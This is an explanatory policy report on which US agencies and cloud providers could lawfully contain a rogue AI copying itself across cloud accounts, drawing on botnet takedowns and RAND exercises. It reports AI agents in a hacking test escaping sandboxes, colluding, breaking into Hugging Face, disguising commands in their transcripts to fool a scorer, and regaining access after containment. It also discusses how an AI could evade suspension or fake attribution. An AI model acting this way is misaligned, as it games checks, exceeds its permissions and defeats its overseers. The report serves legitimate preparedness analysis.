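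The latest operation, which the Justice Department announced on November 12 in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), targeted malware that had led to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims. The authorities removed the malware from more than 100 servers and seized US domain names, according to *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains* (Phillips, 2026).

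### Trickbot: the military and a civil court

Cyber Command has also reportedly disrupted a botnet, and it may have changed software on American computers by doing so. Trickbot was a botnet of at least a million infected devices worldwide, run by Russian-speaking criminals who used it to steal bank passwords and spread ransomware. On September 22 and October 1, 2020, someone used the criminals' control system to send the infected computers a new settings file, which replaced the control server's address with one that pointed each computer back to itself. Someone also filled Trickbot's database with millions of false records.

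Four unnamed US officials told the Washington Post that Cyber Command was responsible and that the aim was to protect the coming presidential election. The command declined to comment. *Persistently Engaging TrickBot* (Chesney, 2020) said this appeared to be the command's first publicly known operation against a non-state group outside an armed conflict.

The settings file probably reached computers in the United States. KrebsOnSecurity (2020), a security news site, reported that the sender had issued the command to "all infected systems", and Trickbot had many American victims. If it did reach them, Cyber Command changed how malware behaved on private US computers, apparently without the owners' consent. That would be the closest known precedent for a military operation against a rogue AI in the United States. But the precedent is weak. The government has published no legal justification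 for the operation, and no court has reviewed it. The opponents were also foreign criminals, and the operators may have directly accessed only the control system.

The effect was brief. By October 10, a researcher who monitored the group said its ransomware operations were "pretty much back in full swing". Chesney thought repeated disruption could still be worthwhile because the criminals would have to spend time and money on repairs.

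Microsoft attacked the same botnet through a civil lawsuit. It asked a federal court in Virginia for an order against Trickbot's control servers, arguing in part that the malware infringed Microsoft's copyright. According to Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020), the order let the company and its partners disable the servers' internet addresses, make their contents inaccessible, cut off services to the operators and block them from buying or leasing more servers.

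The criminals set up 59 replacements, and Microsoft went back to court for further orders. By October 18 it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified around the world, according to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020). Microsoft could sometimes find a new server, work out the legal basis for acting and have it disabled in under three hours. One hosting provider acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft.

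An order like this could be very useful against an AI that rents its servers, because it could stop hosting companies from renting it more. The plaintiff would still have to sue somebody. Microsoft was able to sue criminals it could not name, but a court might not accept a lawsuit against software alone. If the AI had opened accounts through a shell company, the plaintiff could sue that company.

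Federal prosecutors can also seek civil orders. In 2014 they used laws against fraud and illegal interception to make domain registries redirect traffic from a botnet called Gameover Zeus, according to the Congressional Research Service. The fraud statute might cover an AI that was stealing money, though there would be the same difficulty about who committed the fraud.

### Private companies under the August 2026 memorandum

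The August 2026 memorandum lets private companies hack foreign criminal groups for the government. The administration presents it as a response to online crime. American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to such crime in 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*.

Companies that pass vetting and sign a contract with the Justice Department or Homeland Security can propose operations to spy on a group's computers or disrupt them. Two executive directors, one from each department, must review every proposal and approve it in writing before the company acts. They can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force under international law. The departments may require a company to put up at least $1 million, which it would lose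 if it broke its contract.

Only a "foreign group" that commits cybercrime against the United States or its people can be a target. The group must not be part of a foreign government or operate wholly under one's direction, but the White House tells officials to assume that a group meets this condition unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Without this presumption, officials could spend months arguing about whether a gang was a state agency, because criminals and spies often work together in countries such as Russia.

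The presumption does not help with a rogue AI because it only settles whether a foreign group works for a government, and in the standard case nobody has evidence of a foreign group. The memorandum does not presume that an unidentified attacker is foreign. If investigators found that a gang abroad was running the copies, companies could attack the gang's computers in that country, and officials could treat the gang as an ordinary criminal group until they had good evidence that a government was involved.

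The forty copies in Virginia would still be a problem, because a company must stop if it finds it has hit a US system by mistake. Suppose a company followed a gang's traffic to what looked like a server in Romania but was actually a rented machine in Virginia with the AI on it. The company would have to limit which of the collected data it kept and notify the program's coordinating center, which would tell the Justice Department. The department could then ask the FBI to get a warrant.

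An operation against the server in Virginia would first have to pass the Justice Department's legal review for operations that affect Americans, and that review would probably require a warrant. The company might contribute skilled staff, but the operation would rely on the same legal power the FBI already has.

The detailed operating procedures were due by mid-October. A week after the memorandum, the Washington think tank CSIS published *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, which said the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break the effort".

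### A crime without a criminal

A rogue AI might do everything a hacker does without anyone having committed a crime, because section 1030(a)(5), like other criminal statutes, normally applies only to people and companies. If no person or company intended the break-in, the FBI may have no violation to investigate, and so no basis for the kind of warrant it uses against botnets.

This probably would not stop the FBI at first. A warrant does not require a named suspect, and almost every computer intrusion so far has had a human behind it, so an agent who found forty copies of a program using stolen passwords could honestly swear to a fair probability that somebody had sent them. That person might be someone who stole the model or an employee who deliberately released it.

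The difficulty would grow as the FBI learned more. The PlugX operation needed nine warrants, and each application had to show probable cause again. Suppose after a week the developer's records showed that the AI had escaped during a test without anyone's help. The agent would have to tell the judge, who might reasonably ask whose crime the FBI was investigating. The argument about innocent router owners would not resolve this, because in that case Chinese hackers had plainly committed the crime.

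The government could reply that a human was still criminally responsible, perhaps someone who had rented servers for the AI while knowing what it was. That person might be guilty of fraud, but fraud alone would not satisfy Rule 41(b)(6)(B), which covers only investigations under section 1030(a)(5). The FBI would then need an ordinary warrant, or one under the other half of the 2016 amendment if the AI had hidden where it was running. A sympathetic judge might also decide that a program breaking into hospitals was close enough to what Congress meant to forbid, though no known decision settles the question.

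### Rented servers and copies that move

Whether the FBI can use Rule 41(b)(6)(B) also depends on how the AI got its accounts, because the rule covers computers that someone has "damaged without authorization". The Justice Department reads this broadly and considers a router damaged once it has unauthorized malware on it, because the malware impairs the device's integrity. The rule would probably cover a customer's account that the AI had stolen, but probably not a server that the AI had rented through a shell company, since the provider had agreed to let the customer run programs on it.

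The copies might also be in too few federal districts. The rule requires five, and forty copies in data centers in northern Virginia and Oregon would be in only two. This is a small problem, because the FBI could ask a magistrate in each district for an ordinary warrant, but it could grow if the copies kept moving to new districts.

The PlugX warrants suggest how a judge could handle an AI that moves between accounts. The FBI might ask for permission to delete the AI from any US account that showed a particular pattern of behavior. The pattern would have to be precise enough to exclude other customers, which was easy with PlugX because the malware always contacted the same server. An AI that could rewrite its own tools might have no fixed feature like this.

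The AI might not have a control server either. The FBI faced a simpler version of this problem with Kelihos, a botnet whose infected computers passed instructions to one another. Under a series of Rule 41(b)(6)(B) warrants, the FBI fed false routing information into the network until the computers communicated only with a server it controlled. The same method might work on copies of an AI that relied on messages from each other, but the copies might detect the false information and stop relying on the messages.

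The FBI's warrants in these operations covered only computers in the United States. If a copy of the AI moved to Ireland, the FBI would need help from the Irish authorities, much as it relied on the French police for PlugX.

### Is the FBI fast and skilled enough?

The FBI can get a warrant quickly. In the PlugX case, the application form provided for the agent to swear the oath by telephone, and judges have let the FBI carry out these warrants at any hour. Preparing the operation has usually taken much longer. The FBI began deleting the Exchange web shells more than five weeks after Microsoft publicly reported the attacks, although the government spent part of that time urging owners to remove the shells themselves.

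Reaching every machine can also be slow. In early 2021 the FBI had permission to clean computers infected with malware called Emotet. Its cleanup file reached about 2,000 US computers in just over three weeks, but an FBI agent told the court that thousands of others known to have been infected had not yet received it. That pace may be acceptable for malware that waits for instructions. An AI that can copy itself in minutes could replace lost copies much faster, so in the first hours, the provider closing accounts on its own service would probably matter more than any warrant.

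No public study compares the FBI's hacking skill with the NSA's. The takedowns show that the FBI can write commands for unfamiliar devices and test them carefully enough to avoid obvious harm to the owners. They also show how much the FBI depends on others. The French security company Sekoia had found how to delete PlugX. For Operation Masquerade, Microsoft and the telecommunications company Lumen contributed technical work, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center, helped with testing.

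Most of these jobs were also easier than stopping a capable AI would be, because the FBI sent a known command to a known program that could not understand what was happening. In a 2024 operation against another Chinese botnet, someone fought back by flooding the FBI's systems with traffic while agents were removing the malware. The Justice Department said the attack failed, but a rogue AI might try a more sophisticated one.

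The NSA has far more experience than the FBI in breaking into computers whose operators are trying to keep it out, and it can give the FBI technical help. But the FBI would still have to describe the operation to a judge well enough to get a warrant, and it might not know how to remove the AI until its experts had studied a copy.

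## What have real incidents and government exercises shown?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in the largest publicly known incident so far. Two private companies found and stopped the agents, and no role for the NSA or Cyber Command is on record. Nobody learned whose agents they were until about a week after the intrusion ended, which matters because most military and intelligence powers depend on there being a foreign sponsor. Players in simulated White House meetings that RAND ran in 2025 also didn't know who was responsible, and they favored incompatible responses for different suspects.

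### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an AI agent has to break into software and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another.

Some of the tasks were impossible. Many of the agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages through a shared software service, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

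Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrative control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's August technical report. They also used accounts on four other online services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the attack did not improve the agents' scores because they were trying to get around a check that the scorer did not perform.

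METR's investigation had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They read more than a thousand very long transcripts using AI tools that they said were often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so information about that comes largely from the company itself.

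### Who noticed, and who stopped it

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and stopped it on its own systems. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen passwords. It used a freely downloadable AI model to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, because the safety filters on commercial models had blocked its requests. The company described all this on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it knew that an AI agent had carried out the whole attack, but not which model the agent used or who was running the agent.

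OpenAI had missed several warnings. One of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked the shared service offline. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Ten days later it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

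The two companies made the connection partly by luck. On July 19 agents attacking OpenAI's network set off another alert. Investigators who followed up found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and called Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords after its break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

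OpenAI could stop the agents by ending the test, because the models were running on its own computers. In the standard case, the developer could not do that. Even with this advantage, OpenAI took time to find everything. It reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by July 23, then found and shut down another version on July 29.

### Which agencies knew

The FBI knew about the Hugging Face breach before OpenAI did. Hugging Face said only that it had told "law enforcement agencies", but state attorneys general named the FBI in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that also names the FBI. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), and there is no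 public account of what it did with the report. OpenAI later told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, received a briefing and was monitoring the incident, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. MeriTalk reported that the director of FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services for federal use, warned that companies unable to respond to AI attacks at machine speed should not sell to the government.

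Congress mostly asked questions. In a July 31 letter, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing (posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and asked OpenAI who is liable "when AI goes rogue" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

Neither the NSA nor Cyber Command had a public role, but either may have helped privately. The NSA, for example, could have given the FBI technical advice without announcing it. Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, called the incident a "watershed moment", according to Jamison (2026), but he no longer speaks for the agency. It is hard to see what the military would have added, since Hugging Face had contained the intrusion before anyone knew where it came from.

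The FBI apparently found out because the victim chose to report the attack. California requires developers to report critical AI safety incidents to the state, but KQED notes that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

The incident may also be a real example of an intrusion without a criminal. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint. Without an obvious criminal, the FBI could have found it harder to get a warrant to remove the agents from other people's computers.

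### RAND's simulated White House meetings

RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times over about two months, starting in spring 2025. The exercise was RAND's own research, not a government drill, although serving officials took part. In each two-hour session, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

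Each session had 11 to 14 players, for a total of 50. Of these, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth session was made up entirely of officials. RAND says its serving officials came from the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence community. It does not list the Justice Department or Homeland Security, whose agencies would lead the response to a domestic cyber incident, though part of the FBI belongs to the intelligence community.

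In the first half, players learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

In the first half, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could not easily prepare to fight China and ask for its close cooperation at the same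 time.

Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers the attacker might have compromised. These steps avoid the diplomatic problem but can still raise legal ones. A cloud provider can isolate its own data center voluntarily, but the government would need legal authority to force it to.

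In the second half, players in every session wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data center to electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also expected the government to depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the AI was doing, which is roughly what surveillance law would require. RAND lists seven issues that the players' decisions depended on, and legal authority to act inside the United States is not one of them.

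### What an exercise can prove

An exercise like this can show which plans and information people lack. In all four sessions, players asked which systems the government could shut down individually and whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, which is decent evidence that no well-known plan exists. An exercise can also expose disagreements while they are still harmless. Players in two sessions discussed what to tell the public and could not agree whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

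The exercise is not evidence that players would fail to recognize a rogue AI, because RAND deliberately withheld the culprit's identity in the first half. The certainty that followed was also part of the scenario. Real investigators might identify the culprit within a day, or might never do so.

Four short sessions also can't predict what a real president's advisers would do. Most of the players were analysts, nobody had to prepare, and no one's orders had consequences. RAND calls its results an initial view and plans to repeat the exercise with changes, perhaps letting players identify the attacker quickly. The finding about incompatible responses is more reliable than the rest because it doesn't depend much on who played. Anyone choosing between confronting China and cooperating with it would face the same conflict.

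### Choosing a legal basis before the facts arrive

The available legal powers also depend on which of the same three suspects is involved. The right-hand column below is an inference from the statutes as applied to an AI running on US servers.

| Suspect | What RAND's players wanted | What the law would mainly offer |
|---|---|---|
| China | Military preparations against China | FISA orders for surveillance at home, and cyber operations against Chinese systems abroad |
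| Foreign terrorists | A broad coalition, including China | FISA orders for surveillance at home, and possibly military force abroad |
| A rogue AI with no sponsor | Rapid cooperation with China | FBI warrants and the cloud provider's own rights, with the military in support |

The July incident shows how little the government might know when it has to choose how to respond. On July 16 Hugging Face could say that the attacker was an AI agent working through many short-lived virtual machines and public web services. With only that information, a Justice Department lawyer could not have shown probable cause that a foreign power was involved, so the department could not have used FISA's emergency procedure. The president would have had little basis for finding that a foreign power was conducting a campaign of attacks. But the FBI could have opened a criminal investigation that day.

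Unusual skill is becoming a less useful clue to who is behind an attack, though it might once have suggested a government. Jamison reports that Dave Luber, another former NSA cybersecurity director, warned that advanced AI may give many more people sophisticated attack capabilities. By July 2026, an attack could also come from a test that had gone wrong at an American company.

Identifying the model would not settle the question either, because a foreign government could steal an American model or rent access to one. Investigators would also need evidence about whether a person was directing it. In July, that evidence was in OpenAI's transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning at each step. If copies of a model were running on rented servers, its developer would probably not have such transcripts.

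The records might also be false. The agents researched ways to edit their own transcripts because they thought the scorer would read them. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained commands that an agent had successfully disguised, though only on a small scale. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity in its logs. An AI could presumably try to leave evidence that made it look like a Chinese operation.

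Wrongly blaming a foreign government for an attack does more harm than wrongly treating the attack as a domestic crime. The government might decide that China is responsible and have Cyber Command delete files from a server in Virginia. If the attacker turns out to be an American company's runaway test, the government can no longer argue that the military was defending the country against a foreign power, and the files are already gone. If the FBI instead starts with a criminal warrant and later finds Chinese officers behind the attack, the warrant is still valid, and the government can add intelligence and military measures. Starting with a criminal investigation is therefore safer when nobody knows who is responsible, as long as it is fast enough.

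### Deciding that it is an emergency

Someone also has to decide whether an incident is serious enough to involve the government. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found that detection depends mainly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with little independent checking.

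A year later, OpenAI's experience fit that description closely. Even after the warnings in May and June, the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the agents were doing. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. If a developer's own security staff can look at this behavior and let the test continue, the developer is unlikely to tell the government about it in time.

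Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents and keep better track of computing resources. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Reporting would also help with the legal problem, because a developer that reported an incident on the first day could tell investigators whose model was involved.

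In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes escalating levels of response. For an AI that is deliberately resisting human control, the lowest level includes closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and using other AI systems against it. The next includes shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. The highest includes shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher argues that these steps need an authorization system at the national security level, prepared in advance.

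The framework covers only catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so the July incident was probably not severe enough to qualify. But the incident did fit Gruetzemacher's warning that an AI may come back after containment if nobody has fully removed it. On July 19, agents using a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

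Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and suggests that a response should still work when both are poor. That may be true technically, but it is harder to achieve legally, because even the lowest level of the framework includes monitoring, which can be a crime without the right legal authority. The framework also sorts incidents by whether the AI is resisting control, whereas the government's strongest powers depend on whether a foreign state or group is behind the incident. Without knowing this, Cyber Command could use few of its powers, although a cloud provider could still isolate a suspicious account.

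## If an AI copied itself across US cloud accounts, who could lawfully do what?

The cloud provider could lawfully act first by suspending the accounts, which its terms of service clearly allow. The FBI could open an investigation the same day and enter the accounts with a warrant. CISA and the NSA could advise, and Cyber Command would have little to do unless the provider lost control of its systems. Much of the rest is inference, because no known court has applied the government's powers to an AI that nobody controls.

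Suppose forty copies of the AI are running on one provider's servers in Virginia and Oregon. The AI rented thirty of the accounts through a shell company and stole the other ten from real customers.

### How a provider can suspend an account

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest US cloud providers, all reserve the right to suspend a dangerous account at once. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), can suspend an account "immediately upon notice" under its customer agreement if it reasonably determines that the account poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, or could be fraudulent. A separate policy from AWS (2021) bans attacks on other computers and, without mentioning notice, lets the company disable anything that breaks the ban.

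Under its April 2026 terms, Google Cloud normally gives customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable use policy. That would be far too long to wait if an AI can copy itself in minutes, but the exceptions cover almost any rogue AI. Google can suspend an account immediately to protect its services or other customers, or if it suspects unauthorized access. It can also do so if a customer breaks any of several listed restrictions. One of these forbids violating the acceptable use policy, which, read literally, removes the 24-hour period for most breaches.

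Microsoft promises reasonable notice before suspending service unless it believes it must suspend immediately, and it limits any suspension to what is reasonably necessary. According to Microsoft's *Online transaction risk management guide*, a suspected violation can be enough to justify suspension. Some smaller companies have similar rights. Cloudflare's *Service-Specific Terms* let it suspend access to its developer services without notice. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, can suspend reserved computing power as soon as it discovers a material violation, under its *Terms of Service* (2022).

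These rights work better against a rogue AI than most government powers do, because they depend on what an account is doing, not on who is behind it. AWS need not show that anyone committed a crime or that a foreign power is involved. It can suspend the ten stolen accounts just as easily, because it generally holds customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorized it. A court might doubt that a shell company run only by a program made a valid contract for the other thirty, but without a contract, AWS would have no obvious duty to keep serving the company.

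A provider that suspended an account by mistake would also owe little in damages. The AWS agreement excludes liability for lost profits and unavailable services, and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months.

### Who may do what in the standard case

The table assumes that the provider controls its systems and is willing to help, and that nobody has evidence of a foreign sponsor. Entries in italics are inferences.

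| Actor | Advise | Monitor | Enter | Disrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Its own systems only | Only with permission | Only by cutting off services it runs itself |
| Cloud provider | Yes | Yes, to protect its property | Yes, within its promises about customers' files | Yes, by suspending accounts |
| FBI | Yes | With a court order, *or in the stolen accounts with the owner's authorization* | With a warrant or valid consent | *With a warrant, while a human crime seems probable* |
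| CISA | Yes | *The provider's own systems, by invitation* | *The provider's own systems, by invitation* | *Only by helping the provider* |
| NSA | Yes | *No* | *No* | *No* |
| Cyber Command | Yes | *By invitation, after an approved request* | *By invitation, after an approved request* | *No clear authority* |

### Discovery

The first sign might be an Ohio hospital's complaint to a cloud provider that one of its servers keeps trying to guess the hospital's passwords. The provider's security staff trace the attempts to a rented account and find several others doing the same.

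It is settled law that the provider can monitor the accounts to protect its own property and, to protect its users from abuse, record which machines contacted each other. The Wiretap Act permits both (U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023).

Whether a provider may open customers' files depends more on the contract. Google reserves the right to review a customer's data and applications when it investigates a possible violation. AWS promises not to access customers' content except to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law. AWS investigators would therefore be safer starting with traffic, billing and login records.

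The developer can help identify the model, but AWS promises not to disclose customers' content to "any government or third party" unless the law requires it, so sending the developer a suspicious file could break that promise. The developer could instead send the cloud provider a digital fingerprint of its model, and the provider could search its own machines for a match.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits the developer from breaking into the accounts, even to delete its own stolen model, because the law has no exception for recovering one's own property. The developer can still disrupt the AI a little by canceling any passwords or services the copies use on the developer's own systems.

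At this stage the government may know nothing, unless the NSA has come across the AI while watching a foreign target and passed the lead to the FBI.

### The first hours

The provider should suspend all forty accounts at the same time. If it suspended them one at a time, the AI might read the emailed notices, and the remaining copies could move.

Suspending an account stops the AI but does not erase it. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, Google shuts down the running programs, emails the owner instructions for appealing, and marks the project for deletion if the suspension lasts more than nine months. The stored files survive as evidence. Anything held only in the machines' memory would probably be lost, so the provider might want to copy it before suspending the account.

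The provider would then call the FBI and CISA. The FBI can open a criminal investigation immediately. If a provider inadvertently obtains messages that appear to concern a crime, the Wiretap Act lets it give them to a law enforcement agency. The FBI clearly qualifies, but CISA and the NSA probably do not, because neither is mainly a law enforcement agency.

All three agencies and Cyber Command can advise. None of them needs to enter or disrupt anything as long as the provider can do it itself.

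The FBI might prefer to leave a few copies running to see whom they contact. With the owner's authorization, it could probably watch the ten stolen accounts under the Wiretap Act's exception for computer trespassers, although the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section leaves some doubt whether software can be a trespasser. The shell company's contract makes the thirty rented accounts harder to watch this way. The provider would also have to accept the risk of leaving a dangerous program running, and the major providers' terms don't require it to.

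If some copies have reached a second provider, the first provider has no rights there. It can warn the second provider's security team, which can then enforce its own terms of service.

### The first day

By the end of the first day, the FBI would probably want the contents of the accounts. It could ask magistrates in Virginia and Oregon for ordinary search warrants. A warrant would also let AWS disclose the contents without breaching its contract, which allows disclosure when a binding government order requires it.

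The ten real customers could speed this up by consenting to searches of their accounts. They would want their files back, and the provider would need their help to tell those files from the AI's.

The NSA could now do more, but only in a supporting role. If its general counsel approved, its experts could help the FBI understand the seized copies and predict where others might be. The settled rules on technical help to other agencies allow this, although nobody is known to have used them for an AI. CISA could send other companies a description of the AI.

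CISA or the FBI could also request assistance from Cyber Command. The Pentagon would have little reason to approve the request if forty suspensions had worked. The case for sending a team would be much stronger if new copies were appearing faster than the provider could find them, but the team would still mostly be helping the provider's staff.

### The first week

The next task is to find copies that are stored but not running. The AI could have saved a copy in an account with no suspicious activity, and a person or another program could restart it months later. The provider can keep searching its own systems, and the FBI can seek warrants for machines elsewhere.

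The AI could also appeal the suspensions. Google's suspension email tells the owner how, and an AI that created a fictitious company could write a convincing explanation on the company's behalf. Google says it will lift a security suspension once the cause has been resolved, so its staff would need to know that these thirty accounts are different from those suspended over ordinary mistakes.

Permanent deletion depends on the provider. AWS can terminate an account immediately if the problem cannot be fixed, and then has no duty to keep the customer's content for the usual 30 days. Microsoft may end a subscription and delete the data if the customer has not fully dealt with the problem within 60 days. Either company should first check that the FBI has the evidence it needs.

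The FBI might struggle to get further warrants if investigators learned during the week that no human was responsible. The provider could keep closing accounts for endangering its systems or other people, as it did on the first day.

### If the provider refuses

If the cloud provider refuses consent, the FBI needs a warrant to enter the accounts, and CISA can only try to persuade the company. Refusal also weakens Cyber Command's position, because soldiers who entered the accounts would lose their best defense under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The warrant requirement is settled, but the conclusion about the military is an inference.

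AWS's contract lets it terminate an account to comply with "requests of governmental entities", and the request does not have to be a court order. Fear of breaking the contract would therefore be a weak reason for AWS to refuse such a request.

Some large customers have negotiated much stronger protection. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, lets CoreWeave suspend OpenAI's service only in a few situations. These include unpaid bills, planned outages, a law enforcement order that expressly requires suspension, and a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave. CoreWeave can't terminate the contract over unlawful use by OpenAI, and it generally can't look at OpenAI's data. The public version of the contract omits some terms.

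This contract would not protect the forty copies, because they are not in the developer's own accounts. It would matter if the AI were running on a cluster of machines that OpenAI had rented from CoreWeave. If OpenAI recognized the danger, it could ask CoreWeave to suspend the service. If OpenAI disagreed, or if the AI had taken over the accounts of the employees who would make the request, CoreWeave would need a formal order rather than just a phone call from the FBI.

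The contract also allows suspension for events outside CoreWeave's control, and CoreWeave could argue that a rogue AI was one. But the contract's examples are events like wars, pandemics and internet outages, so relying on this ground would be risky.

By contrast, CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta lets CoreWeave suspend service "in CoreWeave's sole discretion" to protect the security of its network. The same AI on CoreWeave's hardware could therefore be easy or hard to shut down, depending on which customer had rented the machines.

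### If the provider has lost control of its systems

In this variant the provider is willing to suspend the accounts but can't. The AI has taken over the software that engineers use to manage the cloud, so their commands no longer work.

The provider can still disconnect its own machines by hand. It owns the equipment, and standard terms limit its liability to customers for an outage. But pulling the network cables from a building in Virginia could take thousands of unrelated businesses offline, and would leave the copies in Oregon running.

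Without a foreign sponsor, the case for military help inside the United States is strongest when the provider's engineers have lost control of its management systems. The provider could invite a Cyber Command team into those systems, and CISA or the FBI could request the help. The team should aim to restore the engineers' control so they can suspend the accounts. The provider can consent to work on its own systems, so the team would not need to open a customer's account. The legality of this arrangement is an inference, and a court might still consider it law enforcement if the team was really doing the FBI's job.

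If the team could not restore control, the FBI could remove the copies directly under a warrant, with technical help from the NSA. Cyber Command would need a clearer legal basis than an invitation, such as an attack on the Pentagon's own data in the same cloud.

### If the copies are on hacked private computers

When the copies run on hacked computers instead of rented ones, the machines belong to different owners. If the AI has broken into two thousand company servers in thirty states, no single company can switch them all off, and no terms of service apply to all of them.

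Each owner can remove the AI from their own machine or let someone else do it. But many owners would not know they had been hacked, and contacting all of them would take weeks.

The FBI becomes the main actor, because it can ask one judge for a warrant covering all the machines. The rule for damaged computers in five or more districts fits this variant better than the standard case, because the AI has broken into every machine and rented none, which leaves less doubt that it has "damaged" them. Deleting software under such warrants is established practice, but it is an inference that one could be used against an AI with no human behind it.

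The work would be harder in practice. A provider can suspend forty accounts with a few commands, but the FBI would have to write code that worked safely on many kinds of servers. The developer and the NSA could help write it. Most of the owners would not have invited Cyber Command to act, and it would have no clear power to act without an invitation.

### If the copies are abroad

Moving the copies to Ireland changes almost every government power but hardly affects the provider's. The AWS agreement lets customers choose the region where their content is stored, but AWS's right to suspend covers all of the services, so an engineer in Seattle could suspend an account in Dublin as easily as one in Virginia. Irish or European law might affect what AWS did with the data afterward.

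The FBI would need help from the Irish police. The NSA would be freer to collect information, though only for foreign intelligence. Cyber Command would face fewer domestic restrictions but would still lack clear authority to strike unless a foreign power was behind the attacks. Ireland might also object to a US military operation on its territory. How these rules apply to software is an inference.

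The copies would be much harder to reach if they were on servers owned by a foreign company. No American provider could suspend the accounts, and the US government would depend on that company or its home government to act.

### If a foreign sponsor appears

If investigators found that Chinese intelligence officers were sending the copies instructions, the officers' control of the AI would give the NSA and the FBI a way to monitor the accounts under FISA. In an emergency, a written certification from the attorney general would let the provider help before a judge approved the surveillance and protect it from lawsuits for doing so. These powers are settled, as long as the evidence meets the legal standard.

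The evidence has to show who controls the copies now. Proof that Chinese hackers once stole the model would not be enough by itself, because the AI could have escaped their control since then.

Cyber Command could act against the officers' systems in China, but would still lack clear authority over the forty copies in the United States. The provider could suspend the copies before anyone established who was responsible, although the FBI and the NSA might ask it to wait so they could watch the sponsor.

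### If lives are in immediate danger

If the AI poses an immediate threat to life, for example by altering drug doses at a chain of hospitals, settled emergency rules let a provider hand over customers' files without a court order and sometimes let the police search without a warrant.

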